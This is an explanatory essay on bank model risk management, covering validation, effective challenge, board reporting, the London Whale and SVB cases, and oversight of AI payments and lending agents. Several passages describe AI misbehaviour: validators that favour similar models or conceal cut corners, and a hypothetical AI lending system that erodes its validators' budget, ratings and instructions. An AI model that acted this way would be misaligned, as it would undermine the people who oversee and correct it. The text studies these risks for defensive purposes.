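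A loss may come partly from an algorithm's estimate and partly from later adjustments to it, and good records would show how much each contributed. Suppose the algorithm values a home at $400,000, a 6% add-on raises the offer to $424,000, and the home sells for $410,000. The company loses $14,000 before costs, even though the algorithm's estimate was $10,000 too low. Someone who compares only the final offer with the sale price will blame the algorithm for a loss that the add-on caused. A bank should therefore record the system's original output, each later adjustment and the person who approved it.

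### What triggers a new validation

The 2011 guidance called for a yearly review of each model but not a yearly validation. The FDIC text described repeating the full validation at a fixed interval only as "generally good practice". In 2026 the agencies dropped the yearly review. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* suggests that banks may keep it for their most material models, such as those that rely heavily on market assumptions.

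Under the 2011 text, events could also trigger a validation. A bank had to validate material changes in a model's structure or technique, and any redeveloped model, before using them. If a model's results stayed outside the limits the bank had set, the bank had to adjust or redevelop it. New products, customers or market conditions could call for more validation. The FDIC and the other agencies now write only that the timing of validation varies with several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes."

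Neither text defines a material change. For a credit score, such a change is usually obvious because developers refit the formula every year or two and know when they do. A payments agent may get new instructions and a new tool in the same week, and its supplier may also update the underlying language model. A bank could classify these changes by what they allow the agent to do and how much they alter its decisions. The table shows one possible set of rules.

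| Change to the payments agent | Response before use |
|---|---|
| New wording for emails to suppliers | Rerun a standard set of test invoices |
| New instructions for handling credit notes | Rerun the standard set and add new credit-note cases |
| Supplier updates the language model | Rerun all tests, then run both versions in parallel |
| Spending limit rises from $10,000 to $50,000 | Reassess the risk and test large invoices |
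| Permission to change suppliers' bank details | New validation |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. An engineer can grant access to suppliers' bank details by changing one setting, while a complete rewrite of the agent's emails may not affect payments.

Small changes can also add up. If each weekly update alters 0.5% of the agent's decisions, every update will look harmless when validators compare it with the previous week's version. But after 20 weeks, up to 10% of decisions could differ from those of the version validators approved. Validators should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through full validation.

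Frequent changes also shrink the sample for outcomes analysis. An agent that handles 300 invoices a week and changes every week gives the bank at most 300 results per version. Even a week without errors shows only that the version's error rate is probably below about 1%. The bank can combine results from several versions, but only if it assumes the changes between them made no difference, which is what it wanted to test. Releasing changes once a month would give each version about 1,200 invoices, and a month without errors would show that the rate is probably below about 0.25%. Urgent security fixes could not wait that long, so the bank would need a faster route for them.

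Updates from suppliers are the hardest to control. In 2011 the agencies said banks should expect suppliers to monitor their products and disclose the results to clients. Banks were also supposed to monitor the products themselves, using their own outcomes. A bank can ask for notice of updates in the contract and, where the supplier allows it, stay on a fixed version until the tests are finished. It can also run the same 100 test invoices every night to catch unannounced changes. If an update alters 2% of the agent's answers, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 answers will change (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A language model's answers can vary without any update, so validators first have to measure how much the answers normally differ from night to night.

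Someone still has to classify each change. The developers know the most about it, but they also want to release their work, and calling a change minor saves them weeks of testing. The validators can write the classification rules in advance and regularly retest a sample of the changes that developers classified as minor.

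## Getting effective challenge from independent staff

In 2011 the agencies made effective challenge the guiding principle of model risk management. It depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators who retest a change or question an assumption delay colleagues who want to release their work, and the bank benefits only if somebody acts on the validators' findings.

### Building the three conditions

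According to the FDIC text of the 2011 guidance, people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from those who develop it. For a credit score, this could mean that validators report to the chief risk officer rather than the head of lending, who could delay their promotion. But the agencies judged independence by "actions and outcomes", so a validator who has a separate boss but approves every model would probably not count as independent.

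They also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, which is hard to do well. Paying per review encourages validators to rush, and paying per fault encourages them to list trivial ones. A bank could instead have a second reviewer repeat a few of each validator's reviews every year. It could also check whether the validator's report had already identified faults that appeared after launch.

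Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Suppose the payments agent pays every invoice on the day it arrives, although suppliers allow 30 days. Someone who has worked in accounts payable will see that the bank is giving up a month's interest on $60 million of invoices a year, about $300,000 at 6%. An expert on language models could miss this, because the payments are correct and go to the correct accounts.

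Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior people. The agencies suggested checking the bank's record for a pattern of cases in which validation led to a change in a model or its use. A bank can give validators the authority to restrict a model through a written rule, or it can build that authority into its software. With only a rule, a model may keep running until the validators persuade someone to stop it. If the software runs only models with a current approval in the inventory, developers have to make the case for a model before it can run.

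### Why users' criticism is not enough

The people who use a model every day often notice its faults first. The agencies welcomed users' questions in 2011 but listed several reasons why users might not challenge a model enough. Users may not bother if the model barely affects their results, or if changing it would be expensive or bad for their business line. They focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay. As with overrides, they are less likely to challenge a result that favors them, and they may take good results as a sign that the model carries little risk.

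One-sided criticism can even make a model worse. Suppose a credit score overstates the default risk of 1,000 teachers by 3 percentage points and understates that of 1,000 self-employed applicants by the same amount, so its average error is zero. Loan officers on commission complain about the teachers they had to refuse, and the developers correct the teachers' scores. Nobody complains about the self-employed applicants, because the officers were glad to approve their loans. The score now understates risk by an average of 1.5 points, even though the complaints were justified and the corrections accurate.

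### What the agencies kept in 2026

The 2026 guidance still includes effective challenge and, in some form, all three conditions for it, but omits most of the earlier advice on how to create those conditions.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Separation from development, suitable pay, a culture that encourages questions | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
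| Competence | Technical skill and familiarity with the business | "Appropriate expertise" |
| Influence | Explicit authority, stature, support from higher levels | "Organizational standing and influence" |
| Users' criticism | Useful, but often narrow and one-sided | Useful |

The FDIC and the other agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This extends their earlier remark about actions and outcomes. It makes sense for a small bank, where three analysts may share an office and a boss, because a careful review by a colleague is better than a quick signature from a separate department.

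However, a director can check a reporting line in a minute but has to read the reviews to judge their rigor. Structure also matters most when a rigorous review would be inconvenient. The agencies seem to recognize this when they mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups elsewhere in the text. JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012 show how reviewers can give in to pressure, even at a bank with a separate review group.

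### The London Whale: a new model for the traders

JPMorgan, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, made the trades in London. The "London Whale" trades, as they became known, were large enough to disturb world credit markets. The fullest public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which draws on internal emails, recorded calls and a report by the bank's own task force.

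In late 2011 the bank's management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank needs. Traders estimated that selling positions, the direct way to do this, would cost between $400 million and $516 million, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, proposed a cheaper plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Changes to risk models would account for $7 billion of the cut, and reducing positions for only $2 billion.

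Incentives had already failed by then, because people were trying to change the models that limited their own trading. Studies have found signs of a similar motive at other banks. Martin-Artajo had also asked Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, to design a new value-at-risk model for the office. Competence was in doubt too, because Hagan had never designed one before. He told investigators that he built it in two months under heavy pressure and never fully understood the model it replaced.

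The traders' complaint about the old model had some basis. JPMorgan used a 95% one-day figure, which losses should exceed on 12 or 13 trading days a year. According to Hagan, the bank's losses had not exceeded it once in the previous year. If losses had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the figure each day, the chance of that never happening in 250 days would be about one in 370,000. The old model probably overstated risk in that calm period. That was a good reason to examine the model, but not to let the traders' own analyst replace it in a hurry.

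### Pressure on the review group

The office's value-at-risk limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the office's purchases pushed both the office and the bank over their limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days. The office's chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer that the most important remedy was the new model, which should cut the office's value-at-risk by 44%. Martin-Artajo forwarded that email to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

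On 23 January the risk reporting staff asked for a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million and mentioned that approval of the new model was pending. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer each replied "I approve". Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. The review group therefore had to judge the model while top management was already counting on it. The group had the opposite of the support from higher levels that the 2011 guidance, issued nine months earlier, had described as a source of influence.

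The review group noted that people calculated the figure by hand in spreadsheets, which made the process "error prone", and it asked for plans to fix this and other problems. But it set no deadlines, and the office never completed the plans. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months. This time, according to the task force, the group did not compare the two models' results and did only limited back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more.

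The group approved the model on 30 January. The task force found "some evidence" that the group had rushed because of the pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers were competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, but they lacked the influence, or perhaps the will, to insist on fixes before the model went into use.

### Half the reported risk

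The new model cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million overnight, with no change in what the office owned. The bank considered lowering the office's limit to $70 million but left it at $95 million. The office went from $37 million over its normal limit to $29 million under it. If the bank had also halved the limit, to $47.5 million, the office would still have been 39% over it.

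The traders used the extra room under the risk limit, and the face value of their portfolio rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the new model put the office's value-at-risk at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192 million, well above the limit for the entire bank. An independent validator who kept the old model running for comparison would have seen the gap widen. Instead, Hagan ran the new model himself, spending hours a day entering data into spreadsheets. He said the office never funded a database that would have automated the work.

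Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes one consequence that the task force reported, a formula error that lowered the value-at-risk. According to the task force's report, quoted by the podcast Dear Analyst, the error affected the calculation of relative changes in default rates and correlations. The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates, although Hagan had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the one-point change by the average, 2.5%, gives the correct result of 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5%, gives 20%. The error halved every such change, which made markets look calmer than they were. The task force could not establish how much it had lowered the total value-at-risk. Recalculating a few figures by hand could have revealed the error, but someone other than Hagan had to do it.

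### An accurate warning that nobody heeded

Another of the bank's models, the comprehensive risk measure, gave a much better warning. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, and a quantitative group outside the office ran it. In early March the group reported an estimate of $6.3 billion for late February, about twice January's. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The group's head replied that the office had added $33 billion of positions in the meantime and that this explained the increase. Martin-Artajo disputed the figure and the method.

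In this episode the group had the competence and, at first, the independence to challenge the traders, but it lacked the influence to stop them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the warning came early enough to have prevented very large trades in the second half of March. The eventual loss was so close to the measure's $6.3 billion partly by luck, since the measure describes a bad case and is not a forecast. By 3 April the group's independence also looked doubtful. The head of the London office reported that one of the group's analysts was now working there full-time on ways to reduce risk-weighted assets.

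The office's chief stopped the trading on 23 March, but losses on the existing positions kept growing. In May the bank withdrew the new model and restored the old one. In July it added $660 million to the losses it had reported for the first quarter, because the traders had overvalued their positions. Dimon testified that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk. It did not cause the whole loss, since people chose the trades and also ignored other limits.

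OCC examiners later found that the problem went beyond one hurried approval. Levin's letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs quotes their finding that the bank was using 40 value-at-risk models that its review group had disapproved. The office had used an earlier model for several years without approval because the developers had not supplied the documents the reviewers asked for, and the reviewers had not told senior management. The OCC concluded that the group lacked "stature" and could not provide effective challenge.

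JPMorgan's review group belonged to the risk division, so a director who checked the organization chart would have found it where it should be. This supports the agencies' 2026 statement that structure does not make a review rigorous. But the traders' analyst both designed and ran the model, and separating those jobs more firmly would have made the pressure and the formula error easier to catch. A software lock would also have stopped the 40 disapproved models from being used, even if the reviewers had little stature.

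### Staff or outside firms for an AI system

Opaque AI systems make all three conditions harder to meet. In-house validators know the bank's documents and can ask the accounts staff what a strange invoice means, and the bank can give them authority to suspend a system. But few people understand both language models and accounts payable, and in a smaller bank the only expert on the payments agent may be the person who set it up.

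An outside firm may have tested dozens of similar agents. The FDIC and the other agencies accept outside validation of suppliers' products if the bank oversees it properly. But if the head of accounts payable chooses the firm and renews its $200,000 contract every year, the firm has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one if it also sells the bank help with installing agents. The head of validation can reduce this problem by choosing and paying the firm, and by excluding firms that sell installation work.

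Outsiders also cannot switch anything off. It makes sense for the outside firm to run the technical tests, such as attempts to trick the agent with hidden instructions, and for the bank's own validators to judge whether the agent suits the business and decide whether it may run.

### AI systems as validators

The first argument for using a second AI system as a validator is that it can check every invoice. The payments agent handles about 1,250 invoices a month, and the accounts staff check 250 of them. If the agent gets 1% wrong, it makes 12 or 13 errors a month, and the staff's sample will contain two or three of them on average. An AI validator that reads every invoice and catches only 60% of the errors will find seven or eight.

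An AI system would also be cheap and fast. If a person needs ten minutes per invoice and costs $50 an hour, checking all 1,250 invoices takes 208 hours a month and costs more than $10,000. At 20 cents per invoice, an AI system would cost $250. After a supplier's update, it could check 3,000 test payments overnight, which would take a person about 500 hours. It also has no bonus or promotion at stake, although anyone who can edit its instructions can make it more lenient by changing one sentence.

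The main objection is that the validator may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

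Testing a validator on randomly chosen invoices can hide this weakness. Suppose it judges 98% of them correctly. The agent's errors are mostly on difficult invoices, such as badly scanned credit notes, and the validator may misread the same ones. If it misses 20% of the agent's 150 errors a year, 30 wrong payments get through, and if it misses 60%, 90 do. Its score on random invoices may be almost the same in both cases. Whoever tests the validator should therefore measure how many of the agent's known errors it catches.

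The favoritism that Goel and colleagues found is a separate problem. An AI validator may approve an AI lender's decision because the reasoning resembles its own. Hiding which system made the decision would help only partly, because the validator may still favor a familiar style.

An AI validator may also cut corners without disclosing it, as most of the models in the UK AI Security Institute's cheating tests did. A bank can detect both shared mistakes and weak effort by planting faults. If staff slip 50 faulty payments into the normal flow over several months and the validator catches 45, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 78% to 97%. Staff should take the faults from real past errors or invent them, because a language model may not generate the faults that language models overlook. The validator can also catch errors it would miss by rereading the agent's summary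 if it compares payments with the bank's ledger and the warehouse's own delivery records.

These measures improve competence and, to some extent, incentives, but not influence. JPMorgan's comprehensive risk measure was also an automated warning from outside the trading office, and the office's managers dismissed it. An AI validator needs either a named person who must answer its findings or the technical power to hold a payment until someone does. False alarms limit how much a bank can use the second option. If the validator wrongly stops 2% of payments, the staff will have 25 extra cases a month to clear, and they may start releasing payments without checking them.

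### When the system under review manages its reviewers

Suppose the AI system that runs the bank's consumer lending also sets the budget for model validation. It allocates money according to measurable returns, which favors lending because lending produces visible income, while validation mostly causes delays and prevents losses. If the system cuts the validators' $2 million budget by 10% a year, about $1.2 million will be left after five years. No single cut would look like an attack on the validators' independence, and the system could make them all without aiming to weaken its reviewers.

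Performance ratings can weaken challenge more than budgets can. If the system decides which objections were justified and rates validators partly on how many of theirs were, those who agree with it will get better ratings, even though the measure sounds fair. Some of the others will learn to object less, and some will leave. The remaining team may be fully qualified and sincerely believe that the system works well.

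AI validators could lose their independence faster than human ones, and the loss could be harder to see. A human validator who loses a job over a critical report can complain to a director or a supervisor. If the lending system can rewrite an AI validator's instructions, choose the records it reads or replace it with a model that flags fewer problems, it may do so without anyone noticing. Running the two systems on different AI models does not help if one controls the other.

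Validators' independence here therefore depends on who controls the things they need. Even if they report directly to a board committee and the lending system is barred from setting their budget, the system could still withhold documents or computing time, much as JPMorgan's developers delayed a review by not supplying documents. Someone other than the lending system also has to rate the validators' work, choose and configure any AI they use, and give them access to the loan records.

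A deadline with an automatic consequence can deal with such delays. For example, if the validators have not received the records they asked for within ten days, the lending system's permission to approve new loans could shrink to small amounts. The delay would then reduce the system's lending business, whereas the developers at JPMorgan lost nothing from the delay there.

Directors can still use the agencies' old test of actions and outcomes. They can pick the three most critical validation reports of the past two years and ask what the bank changed because of them, and what happened to the budgets, ratings and jobs of the people who wrote them.

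## Reporting to the board and setting limits on use

Validators' findings help a board only if they arrive in a form directors can act on. Directors have a few hours a year for models and may read one page about them per meeting, so someone has to choose what goes on that page. The board also has to decide in advance what it will do when a figure on the page is bad.

### A one-page report

The 2011 guidance called for regular reports to the board but did not prescribe a format. Under the FDIC text, reports should be clear and comprehensible, because decision makers and modelers often have different backgrounds and may interpret them differently. For AI, Morrison Foerster says internal reports under the OCC examiner framework may include material uses and their owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents and concentrations.

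The invented report below covers most of these items for a bank with 24 top-tier systems. It starts with the highest-ranked ones.

| System | Accountable person | Validation | Status on 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score for the self-employed | Head of consumer lending | Due 18 August, 104 days late | **Board decision needed** |
| Credit score for employees | Head of consumer lending | Completed in May | Approved |
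| Fraud score | Head of card security | Completed in January | Approved |
| Payments agent | Head of accounts payable | Completed in March, retested in November | Approved up to $10,000 per invoice |

The rest of the page covers the whole bank.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier validations more than 90 days late | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Serious findings open past their deadline | 3 | 5 | 5 |
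| Temporary exceptions to policy | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Loan decisions in which staff overrode a score | 6% | **2%** | 3% to 10% |
| Important functions that run on the same AI model | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest loss from one incident | $8,000 | **$61,000** | $50,000 |

Reporting that 96% of validations were on time, instead of 23 of 24, could have hidden the late one. The override rate is below its range, so validators should check that staff are still questioning the scores. Five functions already share one AI model, so adding a sixth would need the board's consent.

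The $61,000 loss came from nine credit notes that the payments agent paid as invoices. The agent handled about 3,800 invoices in the quarter, so its error rate was only 0.24%, which looks harmless. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A board report should cover both.

The head of validation should sign the page. If the owners of the systems wrote it, the late validation might appear as "in progress".

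### Turning a tolerance into a decision

A threshold needs a number, a consequence and a person who has to act. Many boards would agree that they have "a low tolerance for unvalidated models", but that statement includes none of these, and directors could repeat it every year without ever stopping a model.

The hypothetical bank does not allow a top-tier system to stay in use if its validation is more than 90 days late. It applies this rule in stages.

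| Validation is late by | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 day | The owner explains the delay to senior management |
| 60 days | The head of validation warns the board's risk committee |
| 90 days | New lending with the score stops unless the board votes to continue |
| End of an extension | Lending stops, and only the full board can extend again |

Lending stops at 90 days unless the directors act. If stopping it required a vote, the score could stay in use just because the board's agenda was too full.

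The board can check whether 90 days is reasonable by estimating what a delay might cost. Suppose the bank uses this score to make 500 loans a month and, as in the first credit-score example, earns $800 on a good loan and loses $6,000 on a bad one. If the true default rate is 2 percentage points higher than the score predicts, the bank earns an average of $136 less per loan (2% of the $6,800 difference between a good loan and a bad one), or $68,000 less a month. A three-month delay would cost about $204,000. Directors who find that too much can shorten the deadline.

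Exceptions are the easiest way around a threshold. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, subject to other controls such as deadlines and limits on use, so the report should show how often the bank has renewed each exception. The board should also avoid changing a limit at the meeting where it considers a breach of that limit. JPMorgan temporarily raised its limit a week after breaching it.

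The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, so a bank can add these thresholds to its existing limits for credit or operational risk, where directors are used to seeing breaches reported.

### Five possible decisions

The board has five main options for the late credit score.

| Decision | What it would mean here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Lending continues for 60 days while validators finish | The bank bears any hidden losses |
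| Restrict | The bank uses the score only for existing customers | New customers have to wait |
| Require human approval | A loan officer reviews each loan | 250 hours of work a month, at half an hour per loan |
| Add a margin of caution | The cut-off falls from a default probability of 11.8% to 9.8% | The bank may refuse profitable loans |
| Withdraw | The bank stops using the score | It needs another way to decide |

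A margin of caution can cost the bank money by making it refuse profitable loans. An applicant in the middle of the affected range has an estimated default probability of 10.8%. Refusing the loan gives up an expected profit of $66 if that estimate is right, but avoids an expected loss of $70 if the true probability is 12.8%. The margin is therefore worthwhile only if there is roughly an even chance or better that the estimate is 2 points too low.

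The FDIC text also warns that an adjustment that looks conservative may not be. Picking an extreme value from a forecast gives little protection if the whole forecast is wrong, and a cautious assumption may not stay cautious as conditions change. The agencies wanted banks to measure how conservative their adjustments were, and not to use them as an excuse for failing to improve a model. For an agent that produces no estimate, the nearest equivalents to a conservative adjustment are a lower spending limit or a delay before each payment.

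### Approval before an action and supervision during it

"Human oversight" in a board paper can mean two arrangements. The OCC framework distinguishes a human "on the loop", who can step in while a system acts, from a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves each action before the system takes it.

For the payments agent, approval means that no payment leaves the bank until a member of the accounts staff agrees to it. Checking 60 invoices a day at five minutes each takes five hours. Under supervision, the agent pays by itself while someone watches a screen and can halt it. Supervision takes less work, but the person watching can only prevent payments the agent has not yet made.

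The difference matters most in an attack. In the earlier example of 500 fake invoices an hour, a supervisor who notices after 20 minutes is too late to stop about $1.67 million of payments. If the bank holds every payment for an hour before releasing it, the same supervisor can cancel them all. The daily cap on payments would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the attack.

Under the framework, the choice between approval and supervision depends on factors including the potential consequences of the use, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether an action can be reversed. Approval suits rare decisions that are hard to undo, such as changing a supplier's bank details, while supervision suits numerous small actions that the bank can reverse. Approving thousands of actions a day tends to become a formality, so a board that asks for approval should also ask how many people will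 do the work and how often they reject an action.

### Withdrawal needs a tested fallback

A board can credibly threaten to withdraw a system only if the bank can manage without it. Two people could replace the payments agent, since its invoices would take about ten hours a day at ten minutes each. But if the bank withdrew a lending system that makes 2,000 decisions a day, it would need 125 trained loan officers the next morning, at half an hour per decision. If it has only ten, the directors will probably keep a faulty system running, even if their thresholds require withdrawing it.

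The 2011 guidance called for banks to have a contingency plan for losing a supplier and to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house. For more consequential or autonomous uses of AI, the OCC framework suggests that a bank may document and test how it would suspend a system, continue its work and recover. The fallback could be an older credit score, a second supplier whose product runs on a different AI model, or a smaller lending business that people can run by hand. Testing the plan means switching the system off for a day, which may reveal that the old score needs data the bank no longer collects.

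People also lose skills they don't use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and lending is a different kind of work. But these doctors were still practicing every day, and loan officers who have moved to other jobs would probably lose more of their skill.

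When a bank's last loan officers leave, it loses the people who could recognize a bad decision, train replacements or explain to a new supplier what the system should do. A written manual preserves only part of this knowledge. To maintain it, the bank could have people decide a random 5% of applications without seeing the system's answer. For a bank that receives 2,000 applications a day, that is 100 a day, or work for six or seven loan officers. Validators could also compare the officers' decisions with the system's.

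### Silicon Valley Bank: a limit and the model behind it

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had tripled to more than $200 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

The bank had a model that measured this danger. It estimated the bank's "economic value of equity" (the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities) and how far this would fall if rates rose. According to bankregblog's summary of the FDIC's allegations in court, *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, the bank's policy set an inner limit of 8% and an outer limit of 10% on the fall in this value for a one-point change in rates. After a breach, the treasurer had to present a plan for getting back within the limits.

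The bank breached its long-term limits on and off from 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review of the failure. In April 2022 managers responded by changing the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits there longer. The FDIC alleges that one such assumption rose from 5.5 to 12 years.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of bonds and $180 billion of deposits, leaving $20 billion of equity. A one-point rise in rates reduces the value of the bonds by about 1% for each year of their duration, a measure of how long the bank waits for its money. At a duration of four years, the bonds lose $8 billion. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, so the liability shrinks in the same way. If the bank assumes that the deposits have a duration of three years, the liability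 shrinks by $5.4 billion, and the net loss is $2.6 billion, or 13% of equity. If it assumes four years instead, the net loss is $0.8 billion, or 4% of equity, which puts the measure comfortably within its limits even though the bank's bonds are the same.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, calls the new assumption poorly supported. Many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data on them, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner. The bank had a consultant's study to support the change, but it did not back-test its interest-rate models and had no adequate independent challenge to their assumptions. The measure soon breached its limits again. Managers also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

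Managers did something similar with the bank's stress test for withdrawals. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers changed two sets of assumptions, which cut the modeled need for cash by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish the managers' intent, but it objected that a bank should not restore compliance with a limit by changing assumptions.

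### What the directors knew

The board's risk appetite statement left out the economic value of equity. Its only limit on interest-rate risk covered the bank's interest income over the next year and was tested only against a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. In 2022 rates rose by more than four percentage points. The Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about the years of breaches, though the board's risk committee received reports of them. Managers did not give the board a substantial account of the falling deposits until November 2022.

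The directors on that committee had more warning. The FDIC alleges that in January 2022 they received a report that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling" (EVE is the economic value of equity). A reader could see without any mathematics that this plan would change the model rather than the bonds.

A federal judge reached a harsher view in August 2026, in a dispute over the former parent company's deposits. As Legge reports in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*, the judge found that the board's finance, risk and compensation committees knew of the continuous breaches and failed to challenge management effectively. Officers had bought another $32.7 billion of long-term securities in the first nine months of 2021 while over the limit, and never produced the required plan. They testified that they had doubted the model's accuracy,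 but the judge called those doubts unfounded and a pretext.

*FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the ruling put the losses on the bank's securities at $4.52 billion or more. At the end of August the FDIC was still suing 17 former executives and directors, so the courts had not yet decided their personal liability. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, had some interest in blaming its managers, but it also criticized its own examiners, and the court reached similar conclusions about the breaches.

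The fallback also failed. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The bank could in principle borrow from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it had not tested this in 2022 and could not quickly transfer the bonds as collateral. The Federal Reserve concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but might have made its failure more orderly.

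### Whether a summary is enough

Critics of one-page reports can point to this case, because whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out, and a director without expertise won't notice the omission. The bank's investors had the same problem. Bloomberg Law reported that the bank dropped the economic value of equity from its last annual report, issued two weeks before the collapse, without explaining why.

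Many directors would struggle to spot such gaps in a report on AI. Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and senior executives in 56 countries for *Governance of AI* (2025). Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey, and 31% said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45%. The respondents came from many industries and rated their own boards, so the results are weak evidence about banks in particular. Having AI on the agenda is also a much weaker test of oversight than receiving a quarterly report of overdue validations and open findings.

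The usual reply is that directors have to judge how the model was checked rather than the model itself. They can ask who proposed the new assumption, who reviewed it independently, and what the measure would have been without it, even if they don't know how long deposits last. Silicon Valley Bank would have had poor answers to all three questions. Its internal auditors had reported problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

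This reply is mostly right, but the board would need a better page than the invented one above. In the quarter after the assumption changed, a report with only current figures and limits would have shown the bank's risk falling. The page should also list any change to a model, assumption or definition that brought a measure back within its limit, and show the figures under the old and new methods side by side. For the simplified bank, that line would read "4% (13% before the change)".

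Boards still need expertise. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank's board lacked experience with large banks and failed to hold management accountable for managing risk. At least one or two directors have to know enough to recognize an implausible answer. They can also pick one line of the report at each meeting and ask for the documents behind it, which makes it riskier for managers to leave something out.

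The risk committee received reports of the breaches and the buying continued, so better information alone would not have been enough. The bank's policy required a plan after a breach but evidently did not stop the purchases when no plan was made. If it had barred the bank from buying more long-term bonds until the directors approved a plan, the officers would have had to ask the board's permission before buying the $32.7 billion.

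## Checking that the procedure is real: auditors, supervisors and the record in banks

Any bank can follow a model risk procedure on paper without controlling its models. Silicon Valley Bank had a model, a limit and internal auditors who reported problems, yet its officers kept buying bonds. Internal auditors are supposed to notice when a procedure isn't controlling the models, and for years bank examiners had the power to make managers respond.

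### What internal auditors test

Internal auditors have three things to test: the completeness of the inventory, the timing of validations and the effect of validators' criticism.

An auditor who picks 30 entries from the inventory and finds all 30 systems in use has shown that those entries are real, but the bank may also use systems that the inventory omits. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from other records, such as payments to software companies or network logs of which programs connect to AI services, and check that each system found there is in the inventory.

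A bank can also use two such searches to estimate how many systems both have missed. Suppose it finds 80 AI systems in its payment records and 90 in its network logs, and 60 of them appear in both. The logs then include 60 of the 80 systems in the payment records, or 75%. If they include the same share of all systems, the bank has 90/0.75, or 120. The two searches together found 110, so about ten are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because neither search would find a free tool on an employee's own phone.

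To check whether validations are on time, auditors can work out each due date from the last signed validation report and ignore the inventory's status column. A bank may report that 23 of its 24 most important validations are on time when three of the 23 are on time only because someone moved the deadline. Auditors can also compare a model's approval date with the first date in the system's logs. Running a model for six weeks before its approval breaks the bank's policy, even if validators later find nothing wrong with it.

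Testing whether validators effectively challenge models takes more judgment. An auditor might take 20 findings that the bank has marked as closed and look for the change that closed each one. If validators found a credit score unreliable for self-employed applicants and the record reads "users notified", the auditor can ask loan officers whether they received the notice and check whether they still use the score for those applicants. The auditor can also compare draft validation reports with the final versions. If a serious finding became a minor one, the auditor should ask the validator why, without the model's owner present.

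### Signs of an empty procedure

An opinion piece in American Banker argues that some governance is worse than useless because it gives the appearance of dealing with a risk. Its example is a policy that forbids unapproved AI tools. The policy is only an instruction until the bank has evidence that employees follow it and can state the consequence if they don't.

Each of the signs below can have an innocent explanation, so an auditor or director should ask for evidence before drawing a conclusion.

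| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Validators have never rejected or restricted a model | Developers withdraw weak models early | List of withdrawn models, with validators' comments |
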